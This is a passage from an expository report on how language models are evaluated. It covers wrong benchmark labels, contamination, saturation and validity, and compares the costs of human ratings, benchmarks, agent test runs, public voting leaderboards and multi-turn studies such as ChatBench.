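The last audit doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the labels are wrong, because some revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Experts can also dispute a correction. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the second model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The original label was "less than 1", because computers introduce small rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, although an engineer might defend the original.

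Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after their corrections:

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every score rose by about 8 to 12 points, but no model overtook another. On the questions with a new wording or label, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. Since its overall score rose by 10 points, these questions must make up about a quarter of the test. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the auditors found errors partly by looking at where models disagreed with a label. The auditors also work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen gained no more than its rivals.

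Language models have made such audits much cheaper. *From Small to Large* used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 612 questions, most of which the models in the study had disagreed on or failed. Claude chose its own answer before judging the label, and a second reviewer was told to defend the label. Removing 125 questions that failed both checks raised the scores of all twelve models by two or three points. Their order stayed the same, except that two versions of DeepSeek V4 were no longer tied.

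EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance. They ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 questions and found wrong labels on 63 of the 69 disputed questions. That is 1.2% of all the questions, well below the 6.49% that Gema and colleagues found. The studies measure different things, because Gema and colleagues also counted unclear questions, and their experts examined questions on which models might have agreed with a wrong label.

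When models agree on an answer that differs from the label, the label is worth checking, but it isn't necessarily wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found 134 MMStar questions on which every readable answer was the same option and that option differed from the label. But when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Models learn from similar text and can pick up the same misconception. In the medical audit, there were 94 questions on which none of the twelve models matched the label and at least eight agreed on another answer. The label failed the audit on 59 of these questions and passed on the other 35.

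### Contamination

Contamination makes scores too high, because a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data. If it answers 95% of those correctly, its score rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95%, or 75%. That five-point increase is often larger than the gap between competing models.

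Developers may train a model on benchmark questions without intending to. They use huge collections of text from the web, where people post the questions, discuss them and copy them into other datasets. According to Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, so the questions may have been public for years before the benchmark appeared.

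Evaluators have several ways to look for contamination:

- They can search the training data for the questions. This is the most direct method, but few outsiders have access to the data, and a simple search misses paraphrases and translations.
- Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen such a document, but people often copy questions without the string.
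- Dhar and colleagues mention a test that shuffles the questions. A model that has never seen the benchmark should find the published order no more probable than any other. If the published order scores higher than 99 random ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1%. The evaluator needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which companies often don't provide.
- They can write new questions of the same kind and see if the score drops.

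The last method measures how contamination affects the score, while the others mostly show only that the model saw the questions. Models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably helped to raise GSM8K scores over time. A drop could also mean that the new problems are harder, so whoever writes them needs to check their difficulty on people or on models that predate the original benchmark.

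Faulty questions can also help show whether a model has memorised a benchmark. Gema and colleagues found that in formal logic and professional law, models did at least as well on MMLU's faulty questions as on its sound ones. A model that reasons correctly shouldn't match wrong labels, so one that does may have memorised them. This evidence is weaker for law than for logic, because many of the law questions are faulty in that they don't specify a country, and a model that assumes American law can reach the label without having seen it.

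Leaked answers sometimes have little effect on scores. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) reports similar scores before and after the removal of questions that models could answer only with web access and that were easy to look up. This result concerns looking up answers during the test rather than remembering them, but it suggests that a few leaked answers needn't distort a large, difficult benchmark. The size of the effect depends on how many questions leaked, how often the model saw them and whether it could have solved them anyway, so subtracting the same number of points from every score wouldn't correct for it.

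Small benchmarks make contamination hard to measure. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI uses for testing, along with their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself, so anyone with the results can compare the two groups. But if a model solves about half the problems, the gap between the groups would have to be about 29 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

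A score can also be inflated without any leak. If a company tests 20 equally good versions of a model on 200 questions and publishes the best result, luck alone could add about 4 points to a true score of 90%. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail the same questions. Researchers across a field can make the same mistake over the years by keeping techniques that happen to work on a popular benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks and lists misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the problems, since commercial competition rewards the highest score.

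### Saturation

A benchmark also stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. Phan and colleagues treat MMLU as saturated because leading models had passed 90%, and warn that models can go from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. Scores on their own benchmark have risen quickly too. On the text-only questions, the best result in their paper was 13.4%, and by February 2026 Zhai and colleagues had measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro with the original labels.

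Faulty questions can cap scores well below 100%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The full collection shrank from 350 problems to 338, and Tier 4 from 50 to 43. If a third of the original Tier 4 problems had fatal errors, a model that solved every sound problem would have scored only about 67% and seemed to have plenty left to learn.

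Near the top of the scale, benchmarks have the same ceiling effect as fluency ratings. If two models each fail one of Tier 4's 43 problems, they tie. The usual formula for the standard error also gives an uncertainty of zero for a perfect score, even though a model that would fail 7% of similar problems has about a 5% chance of solving all 43.

Even a small share of wrong labels matters when models score close to 100%. If 6% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that scores 94% may beat one that scores 93% mostly because it happened to match more of the wrong labels. A score above 94% is suspicious because a model can only reach it by matching some of them. To reach 97%, it has to match at least half, so it has probably learned some of the same mistakes or seen the answers.

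Saturation is partly a success, since it shows models have learned to do something they once couldn't. Developers can still use a saturated test to check that a new version hasn't lost an old skill. But the makers of the next benchmark have to find harder questions, and fewer people can write and check those. This is one reason saturation and wrong labels tend to occur together. Experts dispute about 15% of the answers in HLE, while the test it replaced had errors in about 6% of its questions.

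### Weak validity

Even with correct labels and no leaks, a benchmark may not measure the ability in its title. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmark papers, examining the definition of each ability, the choice of tasks and the interpretation of scores. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

Almost half of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a contested definition. People define "harmlessness" differently, for example, so two tests of it may give different results without either containing a mistake. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their test measured what they said it did, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

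The choice of questions can undermine a test in ways that are hard to notice. At least 27% of the benchmarks drew some questions from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, which is sensible for testing students, but a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

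A task may also require several skills at once. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to read a short story, work out which calculations it needs and do the arithmetic. If it fails, the score doesn't show which step went wrong. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but think its makers should explain more carefully how it relates to broader logical reasoning.

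A model can sometimes score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Dhar and colleagues describe tests in which a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, but could often predict the label from the second sentence alone. This could happen if the people who wrote false statements used "not" more often than those who wrote true ones. One way to check for this is to remove part of the question and run the test again. If the score stays well above chance, the model doesn't need the missing part, and the original score isn't good evidence of reasoning.

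Phan and colleagues write that a high score on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but wouldn't by itself suggest that a model can do research independently. Researchers have to choose their own questions and often don't know if an answer exists. HLE's questions are also complete from the start, whereas users often add details over several messages. Some evaluators try to imitate this by turning benchmark questions into conversations.

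Bean and colleagues' figures depend on human judgement too. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52. The review draws on academic conferences, so it omits many tests that companies publish themselves. Small differences between its percentages mean little, but the 16% figure for statistical testing is low enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that such testing is uncommon.

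### The case for benchmarks, and how to repair them

Despite these problems, benchmarks have advantages over human ratings. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most are public, so anyone can reproduce and verify a result, and that their metrics are clear and objective. An evaluator doesn't have to wonder whether this month's raters are stricter than last month's.

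This openness also helps critics find the errors. Gema and colleagues could recheck MMLU years after its release because its labels were available. When an auditor corrects a label, evaluators can rescore every model whose answers they have kept, without recruiting anyone.

Benchmarks are also better at ranking models than at measuring how good each one is. Correcting a quarter of HLE's text-only questions changed every score but left seven models in the same order, and the medical audit barely changed the order of twelve. Many users are choosing between models and need only the ranking. This defence is weaker when models have similar scores or when one of them was trained on the questions, which is often the case at the top of a leaderboard.

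Correcting the labels is the simplest fix, but it creates several versions of the same test. A model that scores 48% on the corrected HLE isn't necessarily better than one that scored 40% on the original, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show. Evaluators need to name the version they used and rerun older models on the new one. Rerunning them is cheap while they remain available, but companies eventually withdraw them.

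Keeping questions private protects them from contamination. HLE has a private set alongside its public questions, so its makers can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public ones. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and Epoch AI's own review found apparent fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a model through a company's website means sending the company the questions.

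The third repair is to renew the questions regularly. *JFinBench* (2026) uses the latest Japanese certification exams in finance, so official examiners keep supplying new questions. People still have to check the software's output. In early versions, the software mistook lists of statements within questions for the answer options and copied phrases such as "continued on the next page" into the text. Phan and colleagues plan HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of their benchmark.

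Replacing a benchmark's questions can keep models from being tested on ones they saw in training, but the new set may be harder than the old one. The benchmark's makers can test the same models on both sets, or keep some private questions in common, to separate a change in difficulty from a change in the models. They also need a steady supply of experts. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts spent 945 hours checking and revising questions, of which 449 remained. These measures don't broaden a narrow test. For that, its makers have to choose different tasks and check whether the scores predict how well models do the work people want from them.

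## What each method costs as models and tasks multiply

Seventeen experts spent 945 hours on *Classroom Final Exam*, which can now be used to test any number of models, whereas raters have to start again for each one. This usually makes benchmarks cheaper in the long run, but the saving depends on who does the rating, how many models are tested and how much they cost to run.

### The price of a set of ratings

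The wage bill for direct ratings is the product of six numbers:

cost = models × items × criteria × raters × time per rating × wage

An item here is an input, such as a question, that every model answers. Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2023), in *Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization*, paid crowdworkers $0.30 for a judgement that took about 1.5 minutes, which is $12 an hour. Suppose an evaluator pays the same rate for three raters to score ten models' answers to 500 questions on fluency and coherence:

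1. The raters give 10 × 500 × 2 × 3 = 30,000 ratings.
2. At 1.5 minutes each, these take 750 hours.
3. At $12 an hour, they cost $9,000.

Testing an eleventh model, or a new version of one of the first ten, takes another 3,000 ratings, 75 hours and $900. A company that tested a new version every week would spend about $47,000 a year.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The original study paid $0.30 for a choice between two summaries on three criteria, so raters might score both fluency and coherence in one reading, which would halve the bill. But 1.5 minutes is enough only for short texts. If each rating took six minutes, roughly what Popov and colleagues' translators spent on a passage, the ratings would cost $36,000. Small panels also give unstable results, and doubling the number of raters doubles the cost. The formula leaves out the recruitment website's fees and staff time spent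 writing instructions and checking the work.

Comparative rating gets expensive much faster if raters compare every model with every other. With n models, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table uses the same questions, criteria, number of raters and price per judgement as before:

| Models | Cost of direct rating | Pairs of models | Cost of comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9,000 | 45 | $40,500 |
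| 50 | $45,000 | 1,225 | $1,102,500 |

Adding a 51st model would cost another $900 with direct rating. Comparing it with each of the other 50 would cost $45,000, as much as rating all 50 directly.

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, measured how long different rating methods take. They gave people eight texts by four language models and had them judge ten qualities, including correctness and readability. Five people used each method. From the results, Popp and colleagues estimated how many people a study would need to detect differences between the texts, and what it would cost at €12 an hour:

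| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise choice | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

Direct rating needed by far the least total rater time, mostly because it was estimated to need fewer people. Pairwise choice took 2.3 times as long per person, partly because eight texts make 28 pairs, and needed an estimated 14 times as many people. Popp and colleagues had only five people per method, too few to estimate the 14-fold difference well. They also chose one of the best and one of the worst texts from each model, and direct rating might need many more people to separate texts of similar quality.

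The time difference is more convincing. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. All four methods ranked GPT-4 first, but they disagreed about the other models, so the quickest method won't necessarily give the same ranking as a slower one.

### Paying for expertise

Hiring cheap raters may not save money if their judgments are unreliable. For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed people to check whether summaries of stories and biomedical papers were faithful to the originals. In a screening test, candidates judged whether a story supported each highlighted clause of its summary. Half the clauses were false, so guessing would score about 50%. Crowdworkers scored 62%, while freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%.

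Matching one freelancer would take a majority vote of about 27 crowdworkers, even if the crowdworkers' mistakes were independent. The freelancers charged only $15 to $16.50 an hour. For one part of the study, Krishna and colleagues hired people with extensive experience reading research papers, who charged $20.

Krishna and colleagues also reduced the work. Their raters judged each clause of a summary separately instead of giving the whole summary one score, which cut the typical spread between raters' scores from 14.0 to 7.8 on a 100-point scale. When they used only a random half of the clause judgements, the summaries stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, although the raters' scores differed more. This probably saves less than half the time, because raters still have to know the original stories, which averaged more than 5,000 words.

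Specialist judgements take much longer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. For each paper, one or two scientists judged whether each criticism in the reviews was correct, important and supported by evidence. The 109 assessments took 469 hours, or 4.3 hours each. They included 3,868 judgements of individual criticisms, at about 7.3 minutes each.

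If a scientist's time costs $100 an hour, each of these judgements costs about $12, or 40 times as much as a crowdworker's. The 30,000 ratings in the earlier example would cost about $364,000 instead of $9,000. Paying more doesn't guarantee agreement, either. When two scientists rated the importance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they chose the same level only 60% of the time.

### Sharing the cost of a benchmark

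The cost of a benchmark has a fixed part, which every model shares, and a part that each new model adds:

cost per model = (cost of questions and labels ÷ number of models) + cost of running one model

Humanity's Last Exam gives some idea of the fixed cost. Its prizes for question writers came to $500,000, or $200 for each of its 2,500 questions, not counting the organisers' and reviewers' time. Checking alone can cost as much. Experts on *Classroom Final Exam* spent about 2.1 hours checking for each question that remained, which would cost about $200 at our assumed rate of $100 an hour.

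Prizes of $500,000 come to $50,000 per model when spread over ten models, and $1,000 when spread over 500. Even if running the models cost nothing, an evaluator would have to test about 556 models before the benchmark became cheaper than crowdworkers at $900 per model. If the raters were scientists at about $36,000 per model, the benchmark would be cheaper from the 14th model onwards. This compares only prices, since the two methods measure different things. But it suggests that benchmarks save the most money when the alternative is expert raters, or when many organisations share the same test.

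Evaluators can spread a benchmark's cost over only a limited number of models, because they have to replace the benchmark once it is saturated. They may also have to pay for corrections before then.

Evaluators can sometimes reuse expert ratings as benchmark labels. Kim and colleagues turned their scientists' judgements into PeerReview Bench, which applies the same criteria automatically. They used it to score newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, without asking the scientists for new ratings. This turns some of the cost of human-based evaluation into a fixed cost, but the scores then depend on how well a program can apply the scientists' standards to criticisms they never saw.

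### The cost of running the models

Running a model on short questions is usually cheap. If a model writes 5,000 tokens for each of 2,500 questions and its maker charges $10 per million tokens, the whole test costs $125.

Agents cost much more. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and changing its plan when something fails. Every step requires at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list the cost of running three models once on five benchmarks for agents, with prices from June 2026:

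| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |

The full set costs $5,699 to run with Claude 5, $3,095 with GPT-5.5 and $2,747 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number of tasks is a poor guide to the price. Claude 5 cost about $1.40 per task on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, and about $12.50 on Commit0. No model was the cheapest on every benchmark, so an evaluator can't reliably predict the cost of one benchmark from the cost of another.

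These prices are similar to the $900 that crowdworkers would charge to rate another model in the earlier example, so an automatic test can be expensive even when its labels are free. A team that ran GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified 30 times while improving its agent would spend $22,800. Human ratings of an agent would cost more than the benchmark, because someone would have to run the agent first.

Other agent benchmarks cost similar amounts to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. The 242 runs in its data cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each on average.

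Evaluators can save money by using fewer tasks or, as Shi and colleagues do, by stopping each task once the result seems clear. In one of their examples, an agent made the correct code change at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. They trained two small programs on other agents' past runs, one to recognise likely successes and the other likely failures. When either program makes a prediction with high enough confidence, it ends the run and records the predicted result.

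Shi and colleagues tested this on agents whose runs they had left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their results with 95% accuracy. It saved about 30% of the tokens and changed each agent's score by an average of 1.1 percentage points. A change of that size might be acceptable in a developer's daily tests, but not when choosing between two agents a point apart. The method also needs past runs from other agents, so it can't help the first users of a new benchmark.

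### Public voting and paid panels

Public voting sites are the best evidence that human evaluation can scale. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets people use leading models for free. Its voters are unpaid, so the wage in the cost formula falls to zero, although someone still has to pay to run the models. Arena also sells evaluations to companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

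Paid panels can also be large. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking based on the opinions of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic, chatted with two anonymous models side by side and compared them on five points: overall winner, reasoning, communication style, flow of the conversation, and trust and safety.

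The 28 models in HUMAINE form 378 pairs. Having three raters compare every pair on 500 items would take 567,000 comparisons. HUMAINE used 23,978, each with answers to all five questions. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes per comparison, so their pay totalled roughly £54,000, or just under £2,000 per model. On its page *Beyond Technical Evals*, Prolific, which runs HUMAINE, describes a ranking that it refreshes as new models appear.

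HUMAINE needs so few comparisons because the Bradley-Terry model can predict results between language models that nobody has compared directly. Suppose A beats B in three-quarters of votes, and B beats C in three-quarters. Their strengths are then in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, so A should beat C nine times out of ten. This works only if a single scale of strength describes people's preferences well. If voters like A for its jokes and C for its brevity, the prediction may be wrong. HUMAINE also saves effort by choosing pairs whose results are hard to predict, since another easy win for the best model would add little information.

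Its statistical model also allows for ties:

- P(A wins) = e^d ÷ Z
- P(tie) = t ÷ Z
- P(B wins) = e^(−d) ÷ Z

Here d is A's lead over B in skill, t reflects how readily people call a tie, and Z is the sum of e^d, t and e^(−d), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If d and t are both 0.5, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 22% and the rest are ties. If a tie counts as half a point, A averages 0.69 points per comparison with B. A model's score is its expected total against the other 27 models, so 13.5 is average. Software estimates the values of d and t that best fit the votes.

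### Who votes, and what they reward

Arena's voters choose to take part, and they may differ from the wider public. Petrova and colleagues argue that this makes Arena's rankings unrepresentative. For HUMAINE, they recruited people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. If older people were underrepresented on the panel, for example, their preferences would count for more.

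Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over. A voting site with mostly young users could therefore give a misleading ranking for a service aimed at pensioners, and collecting more votes from the same users wouldn't correct it. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to paid participants, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. HUMAINE also covers only people in the United States and Britain.

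Voters may also reward style over substance. Earlier experiments by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people overlooked more mistakes in assertive replies, and a voting site gives its users no particular reason to check facts. HUMAINE's results suggest a similar problem. Magistral Medium was in the group just behind the top two for overall winner and came second for conversational flow, but it came seventh for reasoning and twelfth for trust and safety. Voters may reasonably care about flow, but it may not matter to someone choosing a model for tax advice.

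Operators can partly correct for style by estimating the effects of length and formatting alongside each model's strength. Arena's operators introduced such an adjustment in 2024. It can stop a model from gaining votes just by writing longer answers or using more headings, but it doesn't show whether an answer is true.

Companies could also test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one with the highest score, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes instead of half. A company with weaker models could therefore overtake a rival that submitted only one version.

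Arena's operators replied that every company was welcome to submit more models, so one that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. Publishing the best of 20 versions is fine if it really is better, but the winner has probably also been lucky, and a small company may not be able to afford 20 versions. Collecting new votes after the company has chosen, and ignoring the old ones, would remove the part of the lead that came from luck.

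Even a fair public vote can't measure every quality of a model. In HUMAINE, 10% of answers about the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those about trust and safety. Most people had asked for ordinary information, so they may have seen nothing that revealed a difference in safety. Collecting more votes would give a more precise tie rate but wouldn't show which model is safer. A hospital couldn't use public votes to check its clinical summaries, because members of the public can't judge their accuracy and the hospital couldn't show them patients' records.

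Human evaluation can scale to many models and a huge number of votes when ordinary users are suitable judges and can choose their own topics. Cost is a much stronger objection when an evaluator needs experts, a fixed set of tasks or quick results for an unreleased model version.

### Whether cost is driving out human evaluation

Mei and colleagues' counts seem to show human evaluation in retreat. The table covers papers on longer texts at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP:

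| Conference | Papers on longer texts | With human evaluation | Share of papers on longer texts | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2023 | 289 | 192 | 66% | 21% |
| ACL 2024 | 275 | 177 | 64% | 20% |
| ACL 2025 | 806 | 351 | 44% | 22% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 355 | 196 | 55% | 19% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 381 | 256 | 67% | 20% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 912 | 376 | 41% | 21% |

The share of papers on longer texts that used human evaluation fell sharply in 2025, but the number that used it rose at both conferences. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of ACL papers on longer texts grew by 517, and the number of those with human evaluation grew by 159. If two-thirds of the additional papers had used human evaluation, the same share as in 2023, the increase would have been about 343.

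Schmidtová and colleagues found that between 34% and 42% of the text-generation papers in their collection reported human evaluation each year from 2018 to 2025, with no significant trend over the past decade. The number of papers with human evaluation rose from about 550 a year in 2018 and 2019 to more than 650 in 2025.

Both findings can be right because the studies count different papers. Schmidtová and colleagues include machine translation, which Mei and colleagues exclude. About 30% of recent translation papers use human evaluation, and stable or rising use in translation and other fields could offset a decline in its use in papers on longer texts. Schmidtová and colleagues also searched for papers on a list of established tasks, such as summarisation and dialogue, while Mei and colleagues used language models to identify any paper about longer texts. The sample from Mei and colleagues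 includes many papers on safety and on getting around models' safeguards. If papers like these seldom need raters and have become more common, the share with human evaluation could fall even if researchers on older tasks used it as often as before.

The methods also have different errors. When people checked 356 of the papers that Mei and colleagues' language models had selected, 72 did not belong. Schmidtová and colleagues' keyword search can miss some studies and wrongly count papers that only mention other people's ratings. After 2022, their search also covers fewer venues and leaves out workshops, whose papers tend to use human evaluation less often, so it could hide a small decline in human evaluation.

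Neither study collected researchers' reasons for leaving out human evaluation, so the figures don't show that cost was the reason. There is some older evidence that cost matters. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries from 2018 to 2022 and found that 73% had no human evaluation. Twenty papers described such evaluation as expensive, difficult or slow. Model judges were not yet a popular cheap alternative, so they can't have caused that shortage, although they may make it easier to leave out human evaluation now. Among the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues identified as using modern model judges, 38.6% reported no human evaluation.

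## What both methods miss when people use a model over many turns

Most human ratings and benchmarks score a single reply to a message written in advance. In ordinary use, people read the reply, notice what is missing or unclear, and write again. More raters and better labels make a score more precise, but it usually still covers only one reply.

### Each model creates its own test

A benchmark score is an average over fixed inputs. If M(x) is model M's reply to question x, then:

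benchmark score = average of score(x, M(x)) over all the questions x

In a conversation, only the user's first message can be the same for every model:

- reply 1 = M(message 1)
- message 2 = U(message 1, reply 1)
- reply 2 = M(message 1, reply 1, message 2)

A user's second message depends on the model's first reply and how the user reacts to it. Changing the model therefore changes the user's later messages as well as the model's outputs, so no fixed list of prompts can contain those messages.

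*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks why code using a function called fitMedia plays no sound. Model A explains that variables need to be consistent across function calls. Model B tells the student to check that the sound's name inside fitMedia matches the name they gave it earlier. An evaluator who marked only these replies might accept both as correct. The student then asks for help with the fix. Model A repeats its general point, while model B says which line to find and which two names to compare.

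Ding and Tan made up this exchange, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur. They also gave both models the same second message, although a real student might have fixed the code after model B's first reply and asked about something else.

Scoring every reply separately doesn't solve the problem, because the replies answer different questions. Suppose users start with a basic question, move on to an advanced one if the answer is right, and otherwise try the basic one again. Model A gets 90% of basic questions and 20% of advanced questions right, while model B gets 60% and 15%. The accuracy of their second replies is then:

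- Model A: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%
- Model B: 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 60% = 33%

Model B seems better than model A on second replies, even though A is better at both easier and harder questions, because most of A's users have moved on to the harder ones by then.

### How small faults add up

If 95% of a model's replies are acceptable, the chance of ten acceptable replies in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of twenty is about 36%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

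Errors probably aren't independent, because a model that struggles with a subject is likely to struggle throughout a conversation about it. Suppose 99% of a model's replies are acceptable in four-fifths of conversations and 79% in the rest. The average is 95%, and about 74% of ten-reply conversations will be faultless, compared with about 60% if errors were independent. An evaluator who has only the average can't tell which figure is right.

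Users also correct mistakes. Suppose a faulty reply sends a conversation off track, and each later reply has some chance of bringing it back, perhaps because the user has objected. The table shows how often a conversation would be on track after ten replies:

| Chance that a reply sends the conversation off track | Chance that a later reply brings it back | On track after ten replies |
|---|---|---|
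| 5% | 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 81% |
| 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 7% | 50% | 88% |

A test of single replies measures only the first column, so it would rank the model in the last row below the other three, even though that model would leave more conversations on track than two of those three.

The chance of recovering from an error depends partly on whether the user notices it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters missed more errors in assertive replies, so a confident model may be harder to correct than a cautious one with the same error rate. Users can also make things worse by leaving out a detail or insisting that a right answer is wrong. Measuring the net effect would take experiments with real users.

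### Benchmark questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested models on the same questions with and without users. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and covered physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics. Most of MMLU's errors shouldn't affect the results, because the researchers used only questions that had passed the check by Gema and colleagues and a second check of their own.

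The main study recruited 650 people through Prolific. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the help of an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. Roughly half the participants had to try each question themselves before asking the chatbot. Everyone earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilot studies, but the main results use only the 650 people.

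The researchers also gave each question to each model 50 times without a user. When the model had to answer with a single letter, as in many standard tests, its accuracy differed from that of the people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer in its own words reduced the difference to 10 points. A more realistic test without users can therefore be a much better guide, but even this one poorly predicted how accurate people would be on individual questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy on each question and theirs was about 0.45, whereas it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had made no difference.

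GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank. It was 25 points when the models answered alone in their own words, 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points when they tried the question first. Some narrowing is inevitable, because people who ignored the chatbot would do equally well with either model. Switching models made less difference to these users than the benchmark suggested, though the benchmark could still be right about which model was better at answering questions.

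Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user roughly copying the question and submitting the model's answer. Many people asked a related but different question, sometimes leaving out information needed to solve the problem. Chang, Anderson and Hofman looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got the answer wrong although GPT-4o, working alone, had been right every time. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So in most of these failures, the user never had a correct answer to accept or reject.

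Users also corrected some of the models' errors. On questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time, some people reached the right answer, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had supplied it. In about 10% of these conversations, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and improved as the conversation went on. Llama gained most from this help. Users working with Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate than the model alone on 15% and less accurate on 57%.

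The chatbots were useful overall. When people tried a question before using the chatbot, they went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But participants were paid a small amount to answer four-option questions that someone else had chosen. Someone with a problem of their own might try harder, but would also have to work out what to ask. The models date from 2024, and GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the exact percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

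### Medical advice for the public

In a larger experiment that was closer to ordinary use, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine they had a medical problem at home. In one scenario, a student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to list the conditions that might be the cause and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

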